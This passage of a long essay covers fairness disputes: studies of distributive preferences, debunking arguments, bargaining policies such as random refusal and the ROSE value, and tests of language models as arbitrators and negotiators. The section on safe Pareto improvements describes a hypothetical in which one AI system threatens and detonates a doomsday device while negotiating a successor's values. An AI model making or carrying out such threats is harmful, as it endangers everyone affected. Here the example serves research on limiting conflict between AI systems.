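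The student samples in earlier experiments raise a similar question, as the dispute over economics students showed. *The Missing Type* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) compared students with a representative sample and found inequality-averse, altruistic and selfish groups in the general population, but no inequality-averse group among the students. People who dislike inequality may be less likely to go to university. Alternatively, young people may become more averse to inequality as they age, which would mean the preference isn't fixed for life.

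Americans who leaned towards equality over the largest total were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and to be Democrats, even after Fisman and colleagues allowed for demographic characteristics and state of residence. Selfishness, measured by the weight people gave to their own payoff, had no significant link with either.

It is less clear whether the preference or party loyalty comes first. People who voted Democratic twice became more equality-oriented between 2013 and 2016, so party loyalty may shape the preference as well as express it. The link between party and preference may not extend to the elite. In Slate (2015), Fisman and Markovits argue that elite donors and officeholders in both parties place little value on economic equality.

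Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, had Americans and Norwegians make distributive choices under identical conditions. The two nationalities differed in which inequalities they considered fair, but not significantly in the importance they gave to the total. Growing up in Norway may therefore change someone's view of whether luck or effort justifies a larger share, without changing how much of the total they will give up for equality.

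The characteristics Fisman and colleagues could observe, such as age, sex, income and education, together explained only about 5% of the variation among the 1,002 Americans they studied. The rest can't all be random error, since people's answers in 2013 predicted their answers in 2016. Temperament could explain much of it, but so could upbringing, friends, training and experience at work, which the observed characteristics capture badly.

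### When the same division looks like a bargain

Everyone's views can shift a lot while the differences between people stay stable. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked outsiders to judge the morally best split of a fixed amount between two people, one of whom had an advantage. In one study the pair negotiated on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and in another they could trade with a third party instead.

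In both cases the judgements overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged party, and models from bargaining theory predicted them precisely. When the setting was a donation, the judgements instead favoured equality or the person with less.

For example, suppose two people can earn £100 together, while elsewhere one could earn £40 and the other nothing. The Nash solution gives each person what they could get without a deal plus half of the remaining £60, so the first gets £70 and the second £30. If a donor gives the pair the same £100 instead, the second person seems to need it more. A judge could favour £70 for the first person when they earn the money and £70 for the second when it is donated, without any change of temperament.

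The amounts here were fixed, so this again does not test equality against the total. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's fruit problems did test this, and support for equal benefit fell from 82% to 6% when the numbers represented tastes instead of needs. No effect in the research on personality, genes or culture is close to that size.

Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman have proposed a theory of why people switch, called resource-rational contractualism. On their view, people are trying to find the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could negotiate without limits on time or effort. Working this out fully is difficult, so people use easier methods when these are good enough, such as following a simple rule like splitting equally, or imagining what the others would accept. They save careful calculation and actual negotiation for cases where a mistake would have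 worse consequences.

Two friends who share a taxi may split the fare equally without thinking about who benefits more, but they would probably hire lawyers to divide a company. Someone who saw only the taxi ride would call them egalitarian, even though they might not insist on equal shares when more money is at stake.

This matters for laboratory evidence because a choice between £2 and £2.50 is hardly worth much thought. If the theory is right, raising the stakes should change how people decide, and sometimes which contract they choose. Temperament could still affect when a person switches. Ann might keep to equal shares until the loss reaches £1,000, while Ben starts calculating at £10. To test this, researchers would have to offer the same people both small and large stakes.

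### If temperament did explain the choice

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James described the history of philosophy as largely a "clash of human temperaments". He thought temperament biases philosophers more than any of their official premises do, but that they don't admit it because temperament doesn't count as a reason. If this is also true of views about fairness, people who read Rawls and Harsanyi may side with the one whose conclusion they already liked.

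This suggests what philosophers call a debunking argument, which attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. Applied to someone who insists on contract A, it runs as follows:

1. Party 1 is convinced that equal shares are right because of party 1's temperament.
2. That temperament would have produced the same conviction whether or not equal shares are right.
3. So party 1's conviction is no evidence that equal shares are right.

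The usual reply is that the cause of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Suppose a woman believes her train leaves at 6.10 because she dreamt it. The train may well leave at 6.10, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the dream that it doesn't. Likewise, learning about party 1's temperament couldn't show that contract B is the right choice.

That reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the argument, which concludes only that the conviction isn't evidence. The woman still shouldn't rely on her dream. She should check the timetable, and then the dream no longer matters. The question is whether ethics has anything comparable to check.

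Arguments can influence whether someone prefers equal shares or the largest total, up to a point. Harsanyi's theorem follows from its premises whatever anyone's temperament. But people who value equality will reject his Pareto premise, which others will find obvious. If temperament decides which premises look obvious, it also affects who accepts the conclusion. Still, many people who are drawn to the maximin rule hesitate when they learn that it ranks (50, 50) above (49, 12,000).

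The debunking argument applies equally to both sides. If party 2's confidence in the largest total comes from temperament, it is no better evidence than party 1's confidence in equal shares. To discredit only one rule, a critic would have to show that one temperament is a worse guide than the other.

Brain scans link inequality to a region involved in emotion, but they don't show that utilitarians' concern for the total is free of emotion. Hsu and colleagues associate the total with the putamen, which is part of the brain's reward system. Even if egalitarians do rely more on emotion, an emotional response can be a good guide, as fear of a snake often is.

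A defender of either rule can also reject step 2. Perhaps a compassionate person notices what it is like to be worst off, as someone with a trained ear notices a wrong note. Compassion would then help that person see a real moral fact. A utilitarian can say the same about the ability to take large numbers of people seriously. Without an independent way to check who notices more, neither claim supports one rule over the other.

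There may also be no moral fact for people to get right or wrong, whatever their temperament. If fairness norms are conventions, as Binmore argues, or if what is right ultimately depends on what people care about, step 2 compares the conviction with a truth that doesn't exist. Parties 1 and 2 would then want different things without either being mistaken, but they would still have to choose a contract before the deadline.

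Learning that a conviction comes from temperament should therefore make a person less confident in it, but it doesn't give them a reason to adopt the other rule. Party 1 should be less willing to end at (0, 0) for the sake of equal shares, and party 2 has just as much reason to be less willing to end there for the sake of the largest total.

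## How to deal with someone whose idea of fairness differs from yours

If party 1 never gives way, some negotiations will end at (0, 0). If party 1 always gives way, everyone who notices will demand contract B, (40, 120), including people who have no views about fairness. Yudkowsky, who wrote the dialogue about the pie in the forest, later proposed a policy between these extremes, in which you accept less than your fair share only if the other party also ends up with less than you consider fair for them.

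### Accepting less if the other party also gets less

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the policy with a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. They play four rounds and can read each other's source code, so each can predict which deals the other will accept.

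If both players cooperate in all four rounds, they get 12 each. If both always defect, they get 8 each, which serves as the disagreement point. Suppose the other player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and they would get 14. Yudkowsky thinks a rational player should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because anyone who can predict that you would accept this deal has no reason to offer you the one that gives you both 12.

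The new part of Yudkowsky's proposal deals with people who sincerely disagree with you about what is fair, rather than trying to exploit you. Suppose the other player believes that (11, 13) is fair, and is as indignant about your (12, 12) as you are about (9, 14). If you accept (11, 13), you reward people for having ideas of fairness that favour themselves. If you both hold out, you both get 8. Yudkowsky suggests settling for something like (10, 11). Compared with (12, 12), you get 2 points less and the other player gets 1 point less, so they gain nothing from their skewed standard. They can accept the deal for the same reason, because you get less than the 11 they thought was fair for you.

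Each player could prepare a list of such deals in advance. Yours might start at (100, 100), continue with (98, 99) and (96, 98), and stop well above the disagreement point. Each step down your list has to reduce the other player's payoff, even if it reduces yours by more. The other player's list would start from their own idea of fairness, and the two lists should meet unless one player's idea is extreme.

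A policy is exploitable if others can gain by claiming more than is fair under the policy. Whether Yudkowsky's policy avoids this depends partly on what else the other party can do. If a buyer insists on an unfairly low price, selling them half as many goods at that price won't deter them if they can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms. The policy also needs an idea of fairness, and Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution that supplies one.

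### Giving each party what the other thinks is fair

Stuart Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky's post with a simpler rule, under which each player gets what the other thinks is fair for them. If you think 12 is fair for the other player and they think 11 is fair for you, the outcome is (11, 12), which is better for both of you than (10, 11). Neither of you can gain by exaggerating, because your idea of fairness affects only the other player's payoff.

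But this also gives the other player no incentive to be generous, because they get 12 whether they allow you 11 points or 8. One reader imagined "pirates", who care about their own payoff first and, when that is the same either way, prefer you to get less. A pirate could declare that 8 is fair for you and lose nothing. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the pirate would lose a little for every point they denied you, and even a tiny penalty would change their mind.

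Yudkowsky himself defends the penalty by considering its effect on a whole population. Suppose most players think (12, 12) is fair, but a few soft ones would accept 9 and let the other player have 14. Under Armstrong's rule, a player who demands 14 still gets 12 from most people and 14 from the soft ones, so everyone has a reason to demand 14. When two players who demand 14 meet, each gets only the 9 that the other allows. If ordinary players instead let a greedy player have only 11, the greedy player loses 1 point with each ordinary player and gains 2 with each soft one, compared with accepting 12. Demanding 14 is then worthwhile only if more than a third of the population is soft.

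Armstrong's rule is Yudkowsky's policy with a penalty of zero. The reader who imagined the pirates suggested that players who trust each other's reasoning could reduce the penalty until they almost reached Armstrong's outcome, and that players with less trust would need a larger penalty.

A later formal version works for any number of players. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto-efficient among those in everyone's fair set. Roughly, the fair sets are certain to overlap if, whatever the others do, each player has a response that keeps the outcome in its own set, and if those responses don't change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly.

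For example, suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probabilities p and q, and get 2q − p and 2p − q. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that for every point it falls below 1.1, the other must fall at least a tenth of a point below 0.8.

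The situation is symmetric, so suppose both players cooperate with probability p. Each then gets p, and the condition is 0.8 − p ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − p), which allows p to be at most 23/30. Each player therefore cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77. With no penalty, as under Armstrong's rule, each would get 0.8, so most of the loss comes from the conflicting claims rather than the penalty.

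The procedure protects players only from outcomes they themselves consider unfair. If one player considers any outcome fair as long as that player cooperates, and the other objects only to cooperating more than its partner, both will accept every outcome from (1, 1) to (−1, 2). The procedure does not determine which of these they choose.

### Refusing at random

In many negotiations no deal like (10, 11) is available. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested creating one by randomising. If you accept (11, 13) with a probability of 80% and otherwise let the talks fail, you average 10.4 and the other player averages 12, the same as they would have got from your fair deal.

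Samin (2024) points out in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that if the other player expects to get exactly as much from their proposal as from yours, they are indifferent between the two. You therefore have to accept theirs slightly less often. Yudkowsky later described this version in his novel *planecrash*, in which children use it to divide sweets.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a responder a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose they have $10 to divide, and the responder thinks $5 is fair but is offered $4. If the responder accepts 80% of the time, the proposer averages $4.80 and the responder $3.20. The proposer would have done better by offering $5. The same is true for any acceptance rate below five sixths, the rate at which keeping $6 averages $5.

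*Ultimatum game*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains why simpler policies fail. If everyone refused any offer they considered less than fair, a responder who thought $5.00 was fair and a proposer who thought $4.99 was fair would both get nothing. If responders accepted every offer, proposers would offer them almost nothing. The article also gives acceptance rates from an experiment, which the table compares with the highest rates the policy allows.

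| Offer | Policy: accept just under | Responder's average under the policy | People accepted | Proposer's average with these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accept | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

At $4 the responders came close to the policy, but they refused lower offers far more often than it requires. Anger may explain much of this. The article suggests that refusing more often could also make sense when some responders are soft. A proposer who offers $3 averages $4.90 if the responder accepts such offers 70% of the time, and $6.30 if a softer responder accepts them 90% of the time. If more than 1 in 14 responders is that soft and the rest accept 70% of the time, offering everyone $3 earns more than offering everyone $5, so the rest have to refuse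 more often to make $3 the worse offer.

Always refusing less than $5 would also make $5 the proposer's best offer, as a reader of the essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected. Random refusal therefore has no advantage over that rule against a calculating proposer. It helps with a proposer who sincerely thinks $4 is fair and won't offer more, because the responder then averages $3.33 instead of nothing. The same reader worried that overoptimistic proposers would make low offers and hope to have them accepted.

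The policy is also easy to exploit when the proposer can try again. Suppose the responder judges every offer separately, and the proposer starts at $1 and adds a dollar after each refusal. At the rates in the table, the two always reach a deal, but the proposer averages $8.33 and the responder only $1.67. Refusing everything below $5 after the first refusal doesn't solve the problem. In Samin's example, a proposer who opens with $1 still averages $7, getting $9 half the time and $5 the other half.

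The draw therefore has to end the talks. Samin recommends turning down all opening offers, explaining the policy, and making the draw only when the other side has clearly made its last offer. But people sometimes come back with a better offer because they have learned something new, and a responder who refuses to listen will lose good deals. A reader who raised this problem saw no way to allow honest second offers without also letting bluffers exploit the exception.

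*Probabilistic Negotiation* is a first-hand account of trying random refusal at work. The employee told their boss that they would certainly stay after the best performance rating, but that the chance of staying would be 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if they were put on an improvement plan. They received an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, so had to trust that the employee would leave if the roll required it. The employee ran a risk analytics team, and a reader warned that in most other jobs colleagues would see this as a nasty trick and stop trusting anyone who tried it.

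### What the policy costs with contracts A and B

The policy can also be applied to contracts A and B, which none of these proposals discusses. Suppose party 1 thinks (50, 50) is fair and party 2 will sign only (40, 120). If party 1 accepts with probability p, party 2 averages 120p, which is less than the 50 it would get under A if p is at most about 0.41. At p = 0.41, the average result is (16.4, 49.2), so both parties do worse than under A.

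Party 1 loses a lot under this policy. Accepting B outright would give it 40 points, so it gives up 23.6 points on average to protect a claim to another 10. In the ultimatum game, refusing a $4 offer one time in six costs the responder only 67 cents on average. Party 1's loss is larger because party 2 gains so much from B that only frequent refusals can cancel the gain.

The other party can use the same policy. If party 2 thinks (40, 120) is fair and party 1 will sign only A, party 2 can accept A with a probability of just under 0.8, which keeps party 1's average below 40. At 0.79, both average 39.5. Each party therefore prefers to insist and let the other draw lots, which creates a second conflict unless something settles who goes first.

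Armstrong's rule would give them (40, 50), since party 2 thinks 40 is fair for party 1 and party 1 thinks 50 is fair for party 2. To reach it, they could sign B and have party 2 throw away 70 points. This is strange, because A would give party 1 another 10 points and leave party 2 with the same 50. But party 2 considers 50 too much for party 1, and the rule gives neither party more than the other thinks is fair.

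### If the other party is a sincere utilitarian

The argument for penalising party 2 is that, without a penalty, people would claim to believe in the largest total whenever the claim benefited them. A sincere utilitarian isn't making the claim for personal gain, and would accept the smaller share if the positions were reversed.

Suppose you meet the same person twice, first as party 1 and then as party 2. If that person is sincere, you get 40 the first time and 120 the second, for a total of 160. Two equal contracts would give you only 100. If they are bluffing, you get 40, and then they demand equal shares, so you end with 90. Trusting a sincere utilitarian gains you 60 points and trusting a bluffer costs you 10. If your aim is to earn points, it is worth accepting B when at least one in seven of the people who ask for it is sincere. (That share would fall if it became known that the claim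 always works.)

The calculation depends on the two sides swapping places at some point, and a worker whose employer is a sincere utilitarian may never get that chance. The employer isn't exploiting anyone in the incentive argument's sense, but the worker can still object on the moral grounds for equal shares.

A sincere utilitarian also concedes easily. Under party 1's policy, insisting on B produces an average total of only 65.6 points, while A produces 100, so a utilitarian who knows the policy will propose A. This makes utilitarians vulnerable to anyone stubborn enough, including selfish people who only pretend to care about equality. To protect themselves, utilitarians have to consider how conceding would affect later negotiations and sometimes accept a smaller total now.

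Party 1 can't test party 2's sincerity by asking them to choose a rule before a coin toss assigns the places, because a selfish person who didn't know their place would also choose B. But if both sign a binding agreement to follow the rule before the toss, party 1 no longer needs to know whether party 2 is sincere.

Past behaviour is better evidence, especially if party 2 accepted 40 points when somebody else stood to get 120. But party 2 gave up only 10 points by doing so, and a selfish person might do the same to gain 70 in the next deal. A harder test would offer a choice between (100, 100) and (20, 300), where the first payoff goes to the person being tested. A sincere utilitarian would give up 80 points to raise the total from 200 to 320. A selfish person wouldn't give up 80 to gain 70, but might if the reputation would help them in several later deals.

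Party 1 could also sign B on condition that party 2 gives 71 of its 120 points to a stranger who would benefit from them just as much. Party 1 would then get 40 and party 2 would get 49, but the total would still be 160. A sincere utilitarian would prefer this to A, while a selfish party 2 would rather have the 50 points from A. The arrangement also satisfies Yudkowsky's principle, since both parties end up below 50, and party 1 loses much less than it would by refusing at random. A reader of Yudkowsky's post similarly suggested giving a third person whatever the other two would otherwise waste, but noted that this person might secretly pass some of it back as a bribe.

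Someone can fail all these tests without lying. In the lawsuit experiment, people's honest estimates of a fair settlement shifted towards the side they had been randomly given, so party 2 may sincerely believe in the largest total but would stop believing in it if they were in party 1's position. Such a person leaves party 1 as badly off as a bluffer would, so penalising them makes just as much sense.

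### Threats and the ROSE value

Samin extends random refusal to threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose a coin toss over who swerves would be worth 2 points to each. The other driver instead commits to going straight, which gives them 5 if you swerve and −100 if you don't. If you swerve 97% of the time, they average 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 they would have averaged by agreeing to the coin toss. You need to know the other side's payoffs to choose this probability, and Samin advises refusing outright if you know nothing about those payoffs.

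One reader objected that the same argument applies to the person making the threat. You want to be someone who doesn't give in, so that nobody threatens you, but the other driver also has a reason to be someone who goes straight regardless, so that you give in. If you both commit without waiting to see what the other does, you crash. Samin thinks that agents who understand each other would rarely make threats, but the reader saw no clear reason why the target's commitment would prevail over the threatener's.

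Threats also affect what counts as fair, because some bargaining solutions give more to whoever can do more damage. The ROSE value, proposed in 2022, is an attempt to define a fair point that such threats can't move. In its simplest case, Bob chooses what to do and Alice can only pay him. Suppose he has three options:

| Bob's option | Bob gets | Alice gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| His favourite | 40 | 0 | 40 |
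| The largest total | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| A spiteful act | 35 | −100 | −65 |

Under an older solution, the CoCo value, Bob can use the spiteful act as his threat. Avoiding it gains him and Alice 145 points in total, which they split equally, so Bob ends with 107.5 and Alice with −27.5. Under the ROSE value, Alice gives Bob just enough points to make the outcome with the largest total as good for him as his favourite outcome. This takes 10 points, and both end with 40. The spiteful act makes no difference, because Bob wouldn't choose it for its own sake.

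Resisting threats can produce results that look unfair for other reasons. If Bob has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away, the ROSE value has Alice pay him about a cent for it. A reader who raised this example suggested that Bob should phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she would agree to pay $1.01, which covers his costs but still leaves her with nearly all the gain.

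When both people can act, the calculation averages over who moves first, so the gains no longer all go to one side. In bargaining problems, the solution gives each party at least as much as a coin toss over who gets their favourite agreement. For contracts A and B, the toss has expected payoffs of (45, 85), and no mixture of the two contracts is better for both parties, so the solution must be the toss. But the pairs in the experiment by Galeotti and colleagues hardly ever chose between an equal and an unequal contract this way.

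The protection is also incomplete. It covers threats by players who can destroy another player's payoff without losing anything themselves, but not every threat of the form "pay me or I will do this", which can be hard to distinguish from an honest offer to do something for payment. Some games also have several ROSE points, so the players still have to bargain over which one to use.

### Making failure less costly

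Another approach is to try to limit the damage when talks fail, without resolving the disagreement about fairness. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine people who send representatives to play a game for them and can agree to change the representatives' instructions. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played.

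*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, to study such agreements between AI systems. In one example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share of those values. The other demands 80%, threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused, and carries out the threat when the first refuses. Suppose they had agreed beforehand to keep their demands but, if these clashed, to fight for control without such devices. Both would have been better off, although they still wouldn't have agreed on what is fair.

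Two sides could agree to simulate a war and honour the result. Or an owner could give a negotiator a surrogate goal, something worthless to the owner that the negotiator cares about slightly more than the owner's real property. Anyone who wants to extort the negotiator would then threaten the worthless thing, and the owner would lose nothing if they carried out the threat. This is safe only if the negotiator gives in to the new threats about as often as it would have to the old ones.

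Parties 1 and 2 could agree that if they are still deadlocked at the deadline, they will hold a lottery that gives them a 40% chance of contract A. A failed negotiation would then be worth (20, 20) instead of (0, 0). This helps both of them, provided neither becomes more stubborn.

But getting more if bargaining fails gives both parties a reason to be more stubborn. Party 1 can take 40 points by signing B or hold out for 50. If failure would leave it with nothing, holding out is better on average only when party 2 is more than 80% likely to give way. If failure would leave it with 20 points, that threshold falls to 67%. For party 2, the threshold for holding out for B falls from 42% to 30%. A safe Pareto improvement requires both to keep bargaining as if failure still gave them nothing. People would find it hard to promise this and even harder to prove they would do it, but the designers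 of an AI system might be able to build it in and let others check.

DiGiovanni therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which each side's demands are the same as if the other side hadn't joined the scheme. A stricter condition may also be necessary, because the scheme can still make someone greedier when this one is met. For example, they might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have settled for 50% if they had known beforehand that it wouldn't join. Researchers haven't determined which condition the other side should insist on.

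*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when each side would want to join. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé and colleagues, 2024) explains that sufficiently transparent agents can guarantee each player at least as much as it would get from its least preferred agreement. For contracts A and B, this means at least 40 points for party 1 and 50 for party 2, the same payoffs as under Armstrong's rule. The reasoning is also similar. If party 1 offers party 2 a fallback worth no more than the 50 points party 2 would get by conceding, party 2 gains nothing by forcing the talks to fail.

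These results assume, perhaps wrongly, that the agents commit at the same time, can check what the other would have done in different circumstances, and don't expect those who stay out of the scheme to bargain harder against those who join. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines schemes in which the parties can verify commitments only afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists further worries, including that an agent may stay out to signal how aggressive it is.

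The parties also have to choose a fallback. Party 1 might propose a 40% chance of A, and party 2 a 40% chance of B, which is worth (16, 48). Both are better than (0, 0), but each party prefers its own proposal, for the same reasons as before. Even if they agree on a fallback, it only reduces what they lose in a deadlock. Party 1 can still believe in equal shares and party 2 in the largest total, so they may need the fallback every time they meet.

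## How language models divide resources and bargain

Large language models already negotiate contracts and trade online on people's behalf. In a dispute over fairness, a model can either divide something between other people, as an arbitrator would, or bargain for one side.

### Dividing goods between other people

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested models as arbitrators. They used ten problems from a questionnaire that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in 2007. In each problem, a few individuals want the same indivisible goods but value them differently. Some goods can stay unassigned, and a few problems add a small amount of money. Hosseini and Khanna asked four models from 2024 for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem.

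One of their examples, with two people and three goods, shows how the answers can differ. Person 1 values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Payoffs | Total | What the allocation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good 3 | good 1 | (35, 35) | 70 | equal payoffs |
| good 1 | good 2 | (45, 40) | 85 | neither prefers the other's goods |
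| good 1 | goods 2 and 3 | (45, 65) | 110 | the smaller payoff is as large as possible |
| goods 1 and 3 | good 2 | (80, 40) | 120 | the largest total |

In one of the ten problems, 32.6% of people chose the allocation with exactly equal payoffs. GPT-4o produced it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. The models still ignored the equal allocation when Hosseini and Khanna changed two of the problems so that every other allocation was much more unequal.

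It isn't obvious that models should match people here. In nine of the ten problems, the most equal allocation was not Pareto-efficient. The same is true of the example above, where (35, 35) leaves good 2 unused and both people would do better with (45, 65). A model that rejects such an allocation is avoiding waste, as the pairs who bargained over contracts usually did.

A problem that includes money is a better test. Three people have to share three goods and 5 units of money. If each person gets a suitable good, their payoffs are 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. The total is 135, which is 5 below the largest possible. Among people, 55.1% chose this division, compared with only 8% of GPT-4o's runs and 2% of Gemini's. The other two models never chose it.

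The models' written explanations suggest why. The models mostly handed out the goods one at a time, each to someone who valued it highly. In the two-person example, this gives goods 1 and 3 to person 1 and good 2 to person 2, which yields the largest total, so a model can look utilitarian without comparing totals.

When everybody valued the goods identically, all the models except GPT-4o tended to divide the money equally, which left the payoffs unequal. Suppose two people both value a painting at 60 and a lamp at 40, and there is 20 in money. If each gets one object and half the money, they end with 70 and 50. Giving all the money to the person with the lamp would leave both with 60.

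### Producing an allocation and picking one from a list

Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models a list of four or five allocations, mostly the ones people had chosen most often, and asked for the fairest. GPT-4o picked the equal allocation more than 60% of the time in each of the five problems tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70% of the time in every problem except the one with money.

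In the problem where 32.6% of people had chosen equality, the equal allocation had no other advantage. GPT-4o gave that allocation 1% of the time when it had to write its own answer and more than 80% of the time when it picked from the list.

Ability probably explains part of the gap. Finding an equal allocation means searching through combinations. Three goods and two people allow only 27 allocations, but six goods and three people allow 4,096, and often just one of them is exactly equal. Instructing the models to adopt a persona that cared about minimising inequality didn't help much. GPT-4o succeeded in about 17% of its answers with this persona, and the other models almost never did. If the gap were only a matter of preference, that instruction should have made more difference.

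Ability can't fully explain the results, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B rarely picked the equal allocation even when they chose from a list. Gemini picked it in less than 2% of answers and Llama in less than 1%. Gemini most often picked the allocation with the largest total. All four models behaved similarly when they wrote their own allocations, but they fell into two groups when they chose from a list.

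Newer models may be much better at the search. The tests of 2026 models described below use different tasks, so they can't show whether the gap between producing and picking an allocation has closed. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, but they judge finished allocations instead of producing or picking them.

Judgements are also sensitive to wording, at least in some older models in the same study. An allocation is proportional if each person gets what they consider at least an equal share of the goods' total value. Phi-4-14B, a small model, judged such allocations fair every time under the baseline wording, but only 3% of the time when the prompt described a selfish person. Gemma-3-27B's rate fell from 35% to 27%, which could easily be chance.

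### Equal splits as a shortcut

A model that bargains for one side has to do more than an arbitrator. It has to find out what the other side needs, make a proposal, and keep to what it agreed. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) built a bargaining game in which equal splits are often a poor choice.

Yao and colleagues ran 720 games between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. In each game, two models share a stock of materials such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that turn a certain mix of materials into points. They exchange up to five messages each, then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceed the stock, neither gets anything. A game lasts four rounds. The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information.

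Suppose two parties are dividing 8 units of wood and 8 of stone. Each project earns 50 points, but party 1's projects need 3 wood and 1 stone, while party 2's need 1 wood and 3 stone. If they split the materials equally, each can complete one project, for 50 points. If party 1 takes 6 wood and 2 stone and party 2 takes the rest, each can complete two, for 100 points. Both divisions give the parties equal scores, but the equal split of materials gives each party half as many points.

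The two models asked for equal amounts of a shared material in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness". They interpret it as the models defaulting to an equal split because it was safe and didn't require finding out what each side needed.

The 48.8% of equal splits that fell short of the best joint result is close to the figure for all rounds, which is roughly 48% based on the success rates Yao and colleagues report for each pairing. The comparison might change if equal splits were more common in the easier scenarios.

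A second experiment gives better support for the shortcut explanation. Qwen and GPT-5 mini played another 120 games in which both could see all the projects from the start. The share of rounds that combined an equal split with a poor result fell from 5.0% to 1.7%, as expected if the models had been splitting equally because they didn't know of a better plan. But the share of rounds with the best joint result didn't rise (52.9% before, 50.0% after). The models more often stuck with an early plan, even when a better one was available.

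The models also made little use of turn-taking. The best joint result could favour either side, so two models could have reached the largest total every round and still come out even over the game. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed between rounds in only 16.3% of cases, and steady alternation over all four rounds was rare, at 2.2%. Human pairs facing a contract and its mirror image often chose between them with rock-paper-scissors. The two settings are quite different, but the people seem to have been readier to treat which deal to sign and who should benefit as separate questions.

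### Efficient deals and even deals

In a market, a deal can achieve the largest total without an even split, or the reverse. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks in a benchmark called AgenticPay. The models negotiate over shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats, and have to settle several terms besides the price. Neither side knows the other's valuations.

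The price only moves money from one side to the other, while the other terms can change the total value of the deal. If a longer lease is worth 40 to a landlord and costs a tenant 10, including it adds 30 to the total whatever the rent. A pair that quickly agrees on a fair rent and a short lease misses that gain.

Liu and colleagues score each deal by how much of the largest possible total it achieves and how the two sides share it. They count a deal as efficient if it comes within about 5% of the largest total. An efficient deal also counts as fair if the product of the two sides' shares is at least 0.20, compared with 0.25 for an even split of the largest total. This isn't a demanding test, since it allows any split up to about 72 to 28 at the largest total.

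| Model | Efficient | Efficient and fair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.5% | 8.1% |

Liu and colleagues tested five models, and none reached a deal that was both efficient and fair more than 8.9% of the time. Claude found efficient deals more often than GPT-5.4, but most of them were lopsided, while more than half of GPT-5.4's efficient deals were also fair. As a result, the two models reached deals that were both efficient and fair at almost the same rate.

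The models from 2026 nearly always reached a deal, with between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations running out of time. On average, those deals achieved between 57% and 67% of the largest possible total. The models still miss many of the trades that would benefit both sides.

A lopsided deal doesn't show that a model favours inequality, because each agent bargained for its own side and didn't know the other's valuations, so it couldn't easily check whether the deal was even. The same model played both sides, so a difference in ability between models can't explain the result. The role seems to have affected how hard each model pushed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored higher as a buyer than as a seller (45.6 against 37.8), while Qwen3-VL-32B scored higher as a seller (30.8 against 23.1).

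### People and models trading chips

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and models play the same game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns offering swaps, with nine offers per game. People played two games and kept their gains from one of them as a bonus.

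The researchers recruited 216 people, then replayed the same games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a program written for the game. The program tracked what the other players' values might be and always made the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. Each game had either only human players or only one kind of agent.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The special program did best, achieving up to 80% across the versions, although the other players often refused its offers. Gemini achieved only 42% to 45%.

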